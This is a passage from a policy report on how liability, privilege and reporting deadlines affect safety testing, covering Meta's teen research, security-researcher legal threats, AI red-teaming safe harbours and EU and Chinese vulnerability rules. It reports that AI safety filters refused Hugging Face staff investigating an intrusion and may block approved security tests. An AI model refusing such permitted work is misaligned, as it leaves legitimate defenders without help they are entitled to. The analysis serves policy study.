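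One paper proposes a new privilege for documents that companies create when responding to a breach, along with new duties to disclose forensic evidence. It deliberately leaves out tests done before a breach, because it found little sign that fear of disclosure was distorting them.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied whether its products harmed teenagers and later had to answer for the results in court. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, the documents showed at least three years of research, including a study of more than 50,000 people in ten countries. In one presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In May 2021 the head of Instagram had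 said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small".

In this case Meta had done the research and written it down but not published it. Later documents suggest that its lawyers then began to influence the research. The documents came to light in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) describes four of them, dated between November 2022 and July 2023. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk of lawsuits.

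Meta said the documents were privileged, but Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that they were not, because privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice in this way and did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

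In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and decided that they were privileged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes their reasoning in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta. The federal court found that Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. The state court held that lawyers may advise a client on what research to do in the future and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Judge Williams's ruling because it was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

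The California rulings matter more for testing, even though Meta won them. Under them, a company's lawyers can lawfully steer researchers away from a risky question and keep that advice confidential. Outsiders would then see only that the company had no study on the subject.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted their research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected the claims and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety since the start of 2022. The researchers' claims and Meta's figure could both be true, because a company can approve many studies and still block the most damaging ones. The timing does not show that lawsuits alone caused any restrictions, since Haugen's leak had also given Meta a reason to be more careful about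 what its researchers wrote.

Lawyers used Meta's internal documents against it in several trials in 2026. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and made false or misleading statements, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jurors counted thousands of violations, for a total penalty of $375 million. California's $1 million penalty limit for AI developers also applies to each violation, so a developer's total penalty could likewise depend heavily on how violations are counted.

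A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. The jurors found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. It was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The verdict may help people who want courts to treat AI models the same way. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It appealed in July, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*.

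The Los Angeles jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The Hindustan Times links this split to the evidence, most of which came from Meta's own files. If that is right, Meta was held more responsible because it had more research on paper. But jurors may also have thought that Instagram did the woman more harm.

State governments made Meta's research central to a larger case that reached trial in August. They accused the company of hiding the research (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion and promised stronger protections for children (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

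Much of the case against Meta was that it knew about harm and hid it. A company that had published the same studies and acted on them would have been much harder to accuse of concealment. For AI labs, this is an argument for publishing system cards and transparency reports that include the worst results. But a company could also draw the opposite lesson from these cases, that it should not study harm because the studies will reach a jury.

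### Engineers who avoided reading patents

Patent law offers a clearer example of companies choosing not to learn something. US courts can triple the damages if a company infringes a patent wilfully. From 1983, companies had a duty to take care not to infringe patents they knew about, which usually meant paying a lawyer for an opinion, but they had no such duty for patents they had never seen. Companies told the Federal Trade Commission, for a 2003 report, that they avoided reading competitors' patents for this reason, and some lawyers told engineers not to read patents at all.

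An appeals court dropped the duty of care in 2007 and required patent owners to prove recklessness by an objective standard. In 2011 Congress barred them from using a company's failure to get a lawyer's opinion to prove wilfulness. In 2016 the Supreme Court made higher damages easier to win, and what the infringer actually knew became important again.

Engineers could stop reading patents because they could usually design a product without them. An AI lab cannot give up red-teaming as easily because it uses the findings to train the model. The patent example is therefore most relevant to tests that a lab does not need in order to sell its product, which may include some tests for catastrophic risks.

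### Chatbot lawsuits and red-team records

AI developers now face similar lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

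In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and cited its published safety test results as evidence. GPT-4o, the model their son had used, had scored perfectly when OpenAI tested it with single questions about self-harm. OpenAI later published results from longer conversations, in which the model did worse. The parents argued that the company should have tested long conversations before release and that it had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

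Publishing these results made it easier for the Raines to sue, since the family could find them without pre-trial discovery. But the family also accused OpenAI of testing too little and too quickly, and less testing would have strengthened that part of their case.

The Raine case does show a drawback of improving a test, since the better results revealed what the original test had missed. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs as proof of carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. These rules would cover a new filter, but whether they would cover a new test is less clear. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending this kind of protection to the work companies do after a breach.

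A lab might try to keep its red-team findings privileged by having lawyers supervise the tests. Law firms already sell related services, such as DLA Piper's legal red-teaming, in which lawyers and data scientists examine a client's model together. Nobody appears to have interviewed AI labs about testing under privilege, as Schwarcz and colleagues did with breach lawyers, so it is hard to know how many labs do it.

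The case law on breaches suggests that this would protect only a narrow set of tests. In a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected work that a consultant had done before a breach because its only purpose was to help a lawyer judge whether the company met a security standard. A lab might similarly protect a review of whether it was complying with SB 53. The pathogen tests that its engineers use to decide whether to release a model and how to retrain it would be harder to protect. They look more like Premera's audits, which were not protected even though a lawyer was put in charge of them.

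Keeping the results privileged would also make them less useful, because the lab would have to limit who saw them, and the people training the model need them most. The new state laws would require the lab to publish a summary, which could weaken its claim that the underlying material was confidential.

Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. If the lab still has the model, the victims' experts could ask to run the pathogen questions again. The new answers would not show whether the lab already knew of the problem, which is what matters most for punitive damages. A lab that feared lawsuits would therefore gain more from not discussing a finding in writing than from deleting the test.

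The evidence from breaches and from Meta suggests that companies are more likely to keep testing while their lawyers soften the findings, limit who sees them or keep them off paper than to stop testing. The Meta documents are the strongest sign that lawyers sometimes go further and block research, although no court has decided whether Meta's lawyers did this. Little of this is visible in AI labs so far, and it would not show up in a lab's red-teaming budget.

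### What insurers would add

If courts made AI developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, developers would probably buy insurance against it. Insurers could require safety tests or charge careful developers less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that this would work, because the same approach failed in cybersecurity. Insurers found it hard to judge how secure a company was, so most set prices by its revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little on premiums.

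Insurers also helped spread the practices that Schwarcz and colleagues found in breach investigations. Many policies direct a company to a lawyer as soon as it reports a breach, and lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to tell investigators not to write a report. As a result, the insurers lacked the information to work out which defences prevent breaches. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance to help AI companies limit their legal exposure without making their systems much safer. They make an exception for risks with plenty of data, such as self-driving car crashes.

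Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that rules set in advance, including duties to test, undergo audits and report harm, are more likely than liability to change what developers do. They praise California for concentrating on transparency instead of liability in SB 53. They agree with the critics that lawsuits can lead companies to keep information out of sight, but unlike the critics, they see reporting duties as a remedy. The new state laws leave ordinary lawsuits in place, so labs will face both liability and reporting duties.

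Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes insurers and AI researchers, are more hopeful about insurance in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They see no reason to think that AI will escape the habit of burying forensic findings, but they think insurers could require a structured report on an incident's causes before paying a major claim. They also want governments to change liability and discovery rules that encourage companies to hide incident data. The reporting requirement depends heavily on those legal changes, because without them an insurer would be asking a customer to create evidence that could be used against the customer in court.

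For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A developer without coverage has to pay any damages itself, which gives it more reason to fix a flaw but also more reason not to write down what it knows about the flaw.

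## How legal threats affected outside security researchers

Outside researchers find the vast majority of critical software vulnerabilities, according to Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). Unlike labs, which fear lawsuits from people their products might hurt, these researchers fear legal action from the company whose product they are testing. Security researchers have faced this risk for more than 25 years, and several studies have tried to measure its effect on their work.

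### Lawsuits under computer-crime and copyright law

Most early cases in the United States relied on two statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has, and it lets victims sue. Companies seldom authorize strangers to probe their systems, so a researcher who probes one without permission can appear to have broken the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban can also apply to someone who breaks a device's protections to study its code.

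In 2000 the recording industry invited the public to try to remove its digital watermarks from music files. A team led by Edward Felten at Princeton succeeded, but in 2001 it withdrew an accepted conference paper because the industry had threatened to sue under the DMCA. That same year, the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a talk in Las Vegas, because his employer sold software that removed the protection from Adobe's e-books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the DMCA's ban on bypassing copy protection, lists both cases in *Unintended Consequences* among those that chilled legitimate research.

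A similar case arose under the CFAA in 2008. Three MIT students planned a talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about security flaws in the fare cards of Boston's transit system. The transit authority sued them, and a federal judge ordered them to cancel the talk. EFF represented the students. Later that month, after the conference had ended, a judge lifted the order and refused to silence them for the five months the authority said it needed for repairs, as Claburn (2008) reported in *Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers*.

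Security researchers have continued to face legal action. disclose.io's running list, *Research Threats*, includes a German programmer who found a vulnerability while analysing software for a customer and reported it. A court fined him €3,000 in January 2024 for unauthorized access. The same year, the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher who had drawn attention to data that a ransomware gang had stolen from the city.

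### Disclosure policies, exemptions and prosecutors' promises

Researchers and companies gradually settled on coordinated disclosure as the normal way to handle a vulnerability. Many companies published a disclosure policy, which tells researchers where to send a report and what kinds of testing the company allows. A good policy also promises not to sue anyone who follows it. Some companies added bug bounties, which pay researchers for the vulnerabilities they report. A few bounty programmes existed in the 1990s, and their number began to grow in about 2013.

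NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, published in 2016 by a working group of companies, researchers and civil-liberties advocates, reports surveys of researchers and companies. Fewer than one in five of the companies with the most developed procedures ran a bug bounty. The report also cites a figure from HackerOne, which runs such programmes, that 94% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies had no established channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

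A company's promise not to take legal action protects researchers only on that company's systems and within the limits the company sets. It cannot bind prosecutors or other companies, so researchers also asked for changes in the law.

The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks in a review held every three years. The Librarian granted a limited exemption for security research in 2015 and widened it in later reviews. The exemption must be renewed at each review, and it explicitly provides no defence under other laws, including the CFAA.

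In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that it had told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Section 9-48.000 of its prosecutors' manual defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a vulnerability and then demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify.

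Prosecutors also may not bring a case only because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. A person who red-teams a chatbot through their own account usually breaks only those terms. But the department treats access as unauthorized after the company sends the person a clear cease-and-desist letter. Even then, prosecutors should decline the case if the work meets the definition of good-faith research.

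The Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has two large gaps. It states that nobody can enforce it in court, so a later administration could withdraw it and researchers could not rely on it as a right. It also applies only to federal prosecutors. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) points out that companies can still sue researchers under the CFAA and that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader. Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have gone further by protecting security research in legislation, according to disclose.io's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*.

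### What 75 companies said when researchers asked for permission

A researcher could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the company first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well that works with 75 companies that sold consumer electronics or software in the United States, from startups to some of the world's largest firms. They picked one popular product from each company, such as a printer, a drone or a smart-home device. Four established security researchers, two academic and two independent, then wrote to the companies under their own names to ask for permission to test the product.

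About half of the emails mentioned the DMCA, in case citing the law made companies more cautious. When a company did not reply, three of the four researchers also sent a letter to its legal department. Some people who had agreed to send the requests dropped out, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gave permission | 15 |
| Refused | 5 |
| Replied but never decided | 10 |
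| Researchers ended the exchange, mostly because the company wanted a phone call | 6 |
| Never replied | 39 |

Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Twelve asked the researcher to share any findings with them before publication, four wanted control over what the researcher published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. One approval took eight months. Requests that mentioned the DMCA succeeded slightly less often, but with so few companies the difference could easily be chance.

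The academics received permission from 13 of the 38 companies they contacted, and the independent researchers from 2 of 37. When Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded companies that may never have seen the request and the six exchanges that the researchers ended, the academics still did much better, with 13 of 33 against 2 of 20. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but only four people contacted the companies. Companies may have responded to the academics' personal reputations, since the pair had published more than 150 papers between them.

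The experiment shows that asking permission first seldom gives a researcher legal protection. A researcher who is refused and goes ahead anyway is in a worse legal position than one who never asked. The experiment does not show that 60 companies opposed testing, because a company that ignores a stranger's email has not threatened anyone.

### How many researchers held back

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed researchers they found through the archives of vulnerability mailing lists. Of the 1,369 people they invited, 110 completed enough of the survey to be counted. To avoid steering the answers, they listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment.

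More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid a particular product. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the other reasons for avoiding a product. About half had at some point feared legal action over their research, and roughly a quarter of all respondents had dropped or changed a project as a result. Companies had threatened 22% with legal action, but only two people had been defendants in court.

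Some respondents finished their research but kept the results from everyone, including the company that could have fixed the problem. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Others published anonymously, and some published because they had been threatened.

The researcher section of the NTIA survey drew 414 responses, a little over half of them from the United States. It asked what made people hesitate before reporting a vulnerability and let them choose any number of seven reasons. Sixty per cent chose concern about being threatened with legal action. Yet 92% said they usually reported vulnerabilities to the company or through a third party, and only 4% usually told nobody.

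These answers are compatible, because the survey asked whether people hesitated, not whether they then stayed silent. Researchers more often abandoned coordinated disclosure because the company did not do its part. More than a quarter of respondents had published a vulnerability after a deadline passed without a response. Almost all expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the problem, but only 58% had ever been told.

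Neither survey shows what share of all security researchers the law deters, because the respondents chose to take part. The NTIA group recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and said it expected mostly people who already had experience of disclosure. People who have received threatening letters may be more eager to answer such a survey, which would make the problem look bigger than it is. But people who gave up security research because of the risk, or never took it up, are unlikely to be on a security mailing list, which would make the problem look smaller, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

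The answers also depend on how well people remember their own motives. In the 2017 survey, a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a product. Surveys of researchers also cannot count vulnerabilities that nobody looked for.

Later studies suggest that the legal reforms did not remove the fear of legal threats. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists in which half had received at least one legal threat, though most had not retracted or changed their work. The share who had been threatened is not comparable with the 22% from 2017, because the surveys reached different kinds of people.

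For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. They chose researchers who had experienced legal risk, so the study describes the effects in detail but cannot show how common the problem is. Some researchers abandoned projects or whole fields. Others kept the vulnerabilities they had found secret, which made them targets for anyone who wanted to buy the vulnerabilities. Three were offered large sums for their collections and their silence, according to disclose.io's summary, *Above the Parapets*.

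Researchers interviewed for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, including the CFAA and the DMCA. Many products have terms of service that restrict testing or the publication of results. Neither the copyright exemption nor the Justice Department's policy stops a company from suing for breach of contract. Even threats with little legal basis take up researchers' time and money. One lawyer said that companies often back down as soon as a researcher's lawyer appears, but this helps only researchers who can find and pay for a lawyer.

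### Testing AI models under the labs' terms

Contracts matter even more for AI than for most other software. Anyone can buy a printer and take it apart at home, but most leading AI models run on the developer's own computers. To use them, a researcher must accept the developer's terms to get an account, and can lose that account at any time.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that in early 2024 the terms of the main developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of what red-teaming involves, such as getting a model past its safeguards. To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney while showing that its image generator reproduced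 copyrighted material.

Several labs already offered researchers a safe harbour, but it mostly covered traditional security problems, such as ways to break into someone else's account. Under these policies, a researcher could report an email leak but might lose their account for asking a model questions about pathogens. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

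Longpre and colleagues warned that fear of account suspension might push researchers to study less serious risks, and said that some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledged that the sample was skewed because it left out people who never started because of the uncertainty. They also noted that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could download and test them without an account that Meta could close.

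The paper asked labs for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Someone other than the lab would have the final say on what counts as good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the lab would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety.

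In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers expanded the idea into a full system for disclosing AI flaws. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports and a shared way to send each report to every developer it affects, since the same trick often works on several companies' models. They also proposed that every large developer run a disclosure programme that accepts more than security vulnerabilities and protects the people who report them.

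HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue over it, to waive some of its terms of service and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a small firm builds an email assistant on a lab's model and adopts HackerOne's terms, it agrees not to sue a good-faith researcher who finds that the assistant leaks emails, but the lab can still close the researcher's account. The safe harbour is also voluntary, so it helps most at companies that already welcome testing.

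A researcher also has to work out where to send a report. In June 2026, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers the team consulted did not know that the labs had reporting channels.

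The team designed its reporting tool, FLARE-AI, with help from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The user fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. FLARE-AI can also produce the report without storing it or asking who the user is. The tool makes reporting easier and can help someone who fears a lawsuit stay anonymous, but it does not protect them legally. The team has not yet measured whether people report more flaws because of it.

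Copyright law has offered AI researchers less protection. Some asked for a DMCA exemption to study bias and other problems in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The refusal was largely because the obstacles they described came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. The next three-yearly review, now under way, will decide whether to renew the existing exemption for security research. Comments on renewal were due on 28 September 2026, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* urged researchers who use AI models in their work to say so in their comments. Even if renewed, the exemption would not stop a lab from suspending a researcher's account.

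### How duties on developers could reach outsiders

None of the new AI laws regulates security researchers or makes them liable. The laws could still affect researchers indirectly, because many now use AI models to examine other people's software. If a law makes developers responsible for limiting cyberattacks, a developer may add filters that also block people testing systems with permission. disclose.io describes this possible effect in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and says that the last step is an inference.

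| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State laws name cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks | Text of the California, New York and Illinois laws | Documented |
| The developer's safety framework has to deal with its models' hacking abilities | The same laws, which require a framework for catastrophic risks | Documented |
| The developer makes its models refuse requests, filters them and monitors accounts | Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests all three; labs were already refusing such requests before the laws | Documented as a practice, but not as an effect of the laws |
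| These measures also stop legitimate testers | NIST's draft admits that the two are hard to tell apart; commercial models refused Hugging Face's staff | Documented |
| The laws make the measures stricter than they would otherwise be | No measurements | Inferred |

The fourth step has the clearest example. While investigating the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. They switched to a model they could run on their own computers. The filters delayed the investigation, but this does not show that a law was responsible. Only California's law was in force by then, and labs have their own reasons to keep criminals from using their models.

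The laws' thresholds also weaken the argument. An ordinary security test cannot cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so no state law requires a developer to block one. But developers may be unable to filter requests by the size of the eventual harm. A request that helps a tester find a hole in a hospital's network looks the same as one that helps an attacker, so a filter meant to prevent rare catastrophes would block both.

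Developers also have more to lose by letting an attacker through than by turning away a legitimate tester. The first mistake risks a penalty, a lawsuit and bad publicity, while the second loses them a customer at most. The new laws increase the first risk but not the second. They could plausibly make filters stricter, or at least make developers slower to relax them, but this will be hard to prove, partly because each new model changes the filters anyway.

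Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access to a computer system "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or disrupts the system, so a test that the system's owner has approved does not count as one. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois instead depend on whether the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A test in which a person directs each step clearly falls outside that definition, but an approved test that an AI agent runs overnight may not. In that case, only the threshold for deaths and damage keeps the test from counting as a catastrophic risk.

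disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's wording. It would give a developer's lawyers a reason to let approved tests through, but it has three limits. Connecticut's rules for these developers only protect whistleblowers, so for now the definition mainly affects which warnings the law covers, and not what developers filter. The wording also doesn't forbid a developer to block an approved test. And the model usually has no way to check whether a user who claims to have permission is telling the truth.

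NIST's draft suggests addressing the last problem by giving verified organizations access to a model's vulnerability-finding abilities before other users. This would suit a large security company or a university, but an independent researcher may have nothing to verify. Independent researchers also had the most trouble getting permission to test in the 2017 experiment. disclose.io therefore asks labs to publish what they require of a vetted researcher, so that independent researchers can qualify. It also wants each law to state that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test.

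## What deadlines for reporting software vulnerabilities do

Researchers who find a vulnerability in someone else's product can usually decide whether and when to report it, but companies that make software have less choice. Since September 2021, China has required them to tell the government about vulnerabilities in their products within 48 hours. Since September 2026, the EU has given them 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Critics fear that requiring companies to report weaknesses soon after learning of them will discourage AI labs from looking.

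Private finders set deadlines too. They give the software's maker a fixed time to release a patch (an update that repairs the vulnerability), then publish the details even if the patch isn't ready.

### The EU's 24-hour duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means most software and hardware that can connect to another device or a network. It applies to makers of any size, inside or outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Most of the Act takes effect in December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale.

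Under the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the duty begins when a maker becomes aware that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product. The Commission's guidance treats a maker as aware once it is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty, however dangerous it is. The maker then files three reports:

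- Within 24 hours, an early warning that lists the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, a notification that describes the product, the vulnerability and the attack in general terms, along with any steps that the maker has taken or that users can take.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, a final report on the severity and impact, the update, and whatever the maker knows about the attacker.

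The 14 days start only when a fix or workaround exists, so this article sets no deadline for repairs. Makers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a maker's software updates. The first two deadlines are the same as for vulnerabilities, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The maker files through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the maker makes its main cybersecurity decisions, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The maker must also warn affected users. If it is slow to do so, the national team may warn them.

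Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a first version with a web form in English and no way to submit reports automatically. ENISA has postponed the part that would accept voluntary reports of near misses and unexploited vulnerabilities. No public figures appear to exist yet on how many reports manufacturers have filed, and ENISA is due to report on trends only every two years. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking the reporting duty, but its penalty rules do not apply until December 2027.

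### The experts' letter of 2023

The duty was controversial despite its narrow trigger. EFF, which joined the effort, reports that in October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro asked the EU to reconsider the duty. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) contains the full text of their letter.

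The signatories raised three objections. Dozens of government agencies would hold an up-to-date list of software with unpatched vulnerabilities, and some might use it for spying. Hackers might steal the list, and even a rough description can be enough for a skilled person to work out the vulnerability. Software makers might also become less willing to hear from outside researchers if each report triggered government notifications, and researchers might stop reporting.

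They asked lawmakers to delete the reporting duty or to start a 72-hour deadline only once a fix was public. They also wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and an exemption for vulnerabilities that researchers exploit in good-faith testing.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and Article 14 contains no ban on intelligence use. They did include the researchers' exemption in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU laws. Makers can also mark a report as sensitive, and the national team that receives it may delay passing it on for security reasons. In December 2025 the Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Lawmakers argue in the recitals for early reports on the grounds that national teams need an overview of which vulnerabilities attackers are using,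 because most products are sold across the whole EU.

These changes address much of the objection about researchers. A researcher who reports an unexploited vulnerability to the maker does not trigger a government notification. But the duty still depends on awareness, and a maker that keeps poor records of attacks on its customers will seldom become reasonably certain that one has happened. Careless makers therefore have less to report under the Act, much as negligence law can favour a lab that never ran the test. It is unknown whether any maker has cut back its monitoring for this reason.

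### China's 48-hour rule

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A maker that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability and no fix exists, so the ministry can receive details of flaws that only the maker and the finder know about.

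The rule encourages researchers to report vulnerabilities to the ministry but does not require them to. They generally have to wait until the maker has a fix before publishing details, and they may not release tools for exploiting the vulnerability. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners included an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown vulnerabilities, and thought this probably reflected the rule's first full year in force. Microsoft inferred the cause from the timing, but this is the misuse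 that the European signatories had in mind.

The best-known penalty for late reporting went to a company that had found a vulnerability in someone else's software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure and told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging library used by a huge number of programs. The vulnerability became public on 9 December, and attackers around the world began exploiting it. Later that month Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the vulnerability was.

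Log4j belonged to Apache, and the rule as written only encourages finders to report vulnerabilities. Chinese companies could still reasonably conclude that the ministry expected them to report.

In *Dragon Tails*, also written for the Atlantic Council, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) looked for an effect on researchers. Large software companies usually credit whoever reported a vulnerability, so the team counted credits to people in China. These fell somewhat after the rule took effect, while anonymous credits rose. Some Chinese researchers may therefore have kept reporting to foreign companies anonymously. The data covered less than a year under the rule and varied a lot from month to month.

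Several other things changed in the same period. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests. In 2020 the United States put export restrictions on Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company that had been one of the most prolific finders of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. China's Data Security Law, which made sending data abroad riskier, took effect on the same day as the vulnerability rule. The fall in credits fits the claim that the rule discouraged reporting, but nobody can separate the effects of the 48-hour deadline, the limits on foreign contact, and these other changes.

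### Publishing to the world or telling a government

The evidence on publication is better. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) uses records from the early 2000s from SecurityFocus, a public database, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed vulnerability reports to software makers and normally published them after 45 days. On any given day, a maker without a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the vulnerability was already public.

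Suppose a maker has a 1% chance of finishing a patch on each day that a vulnerability stays secret. Half of such vulnerabilities would have a patch within 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one within about 27 days.

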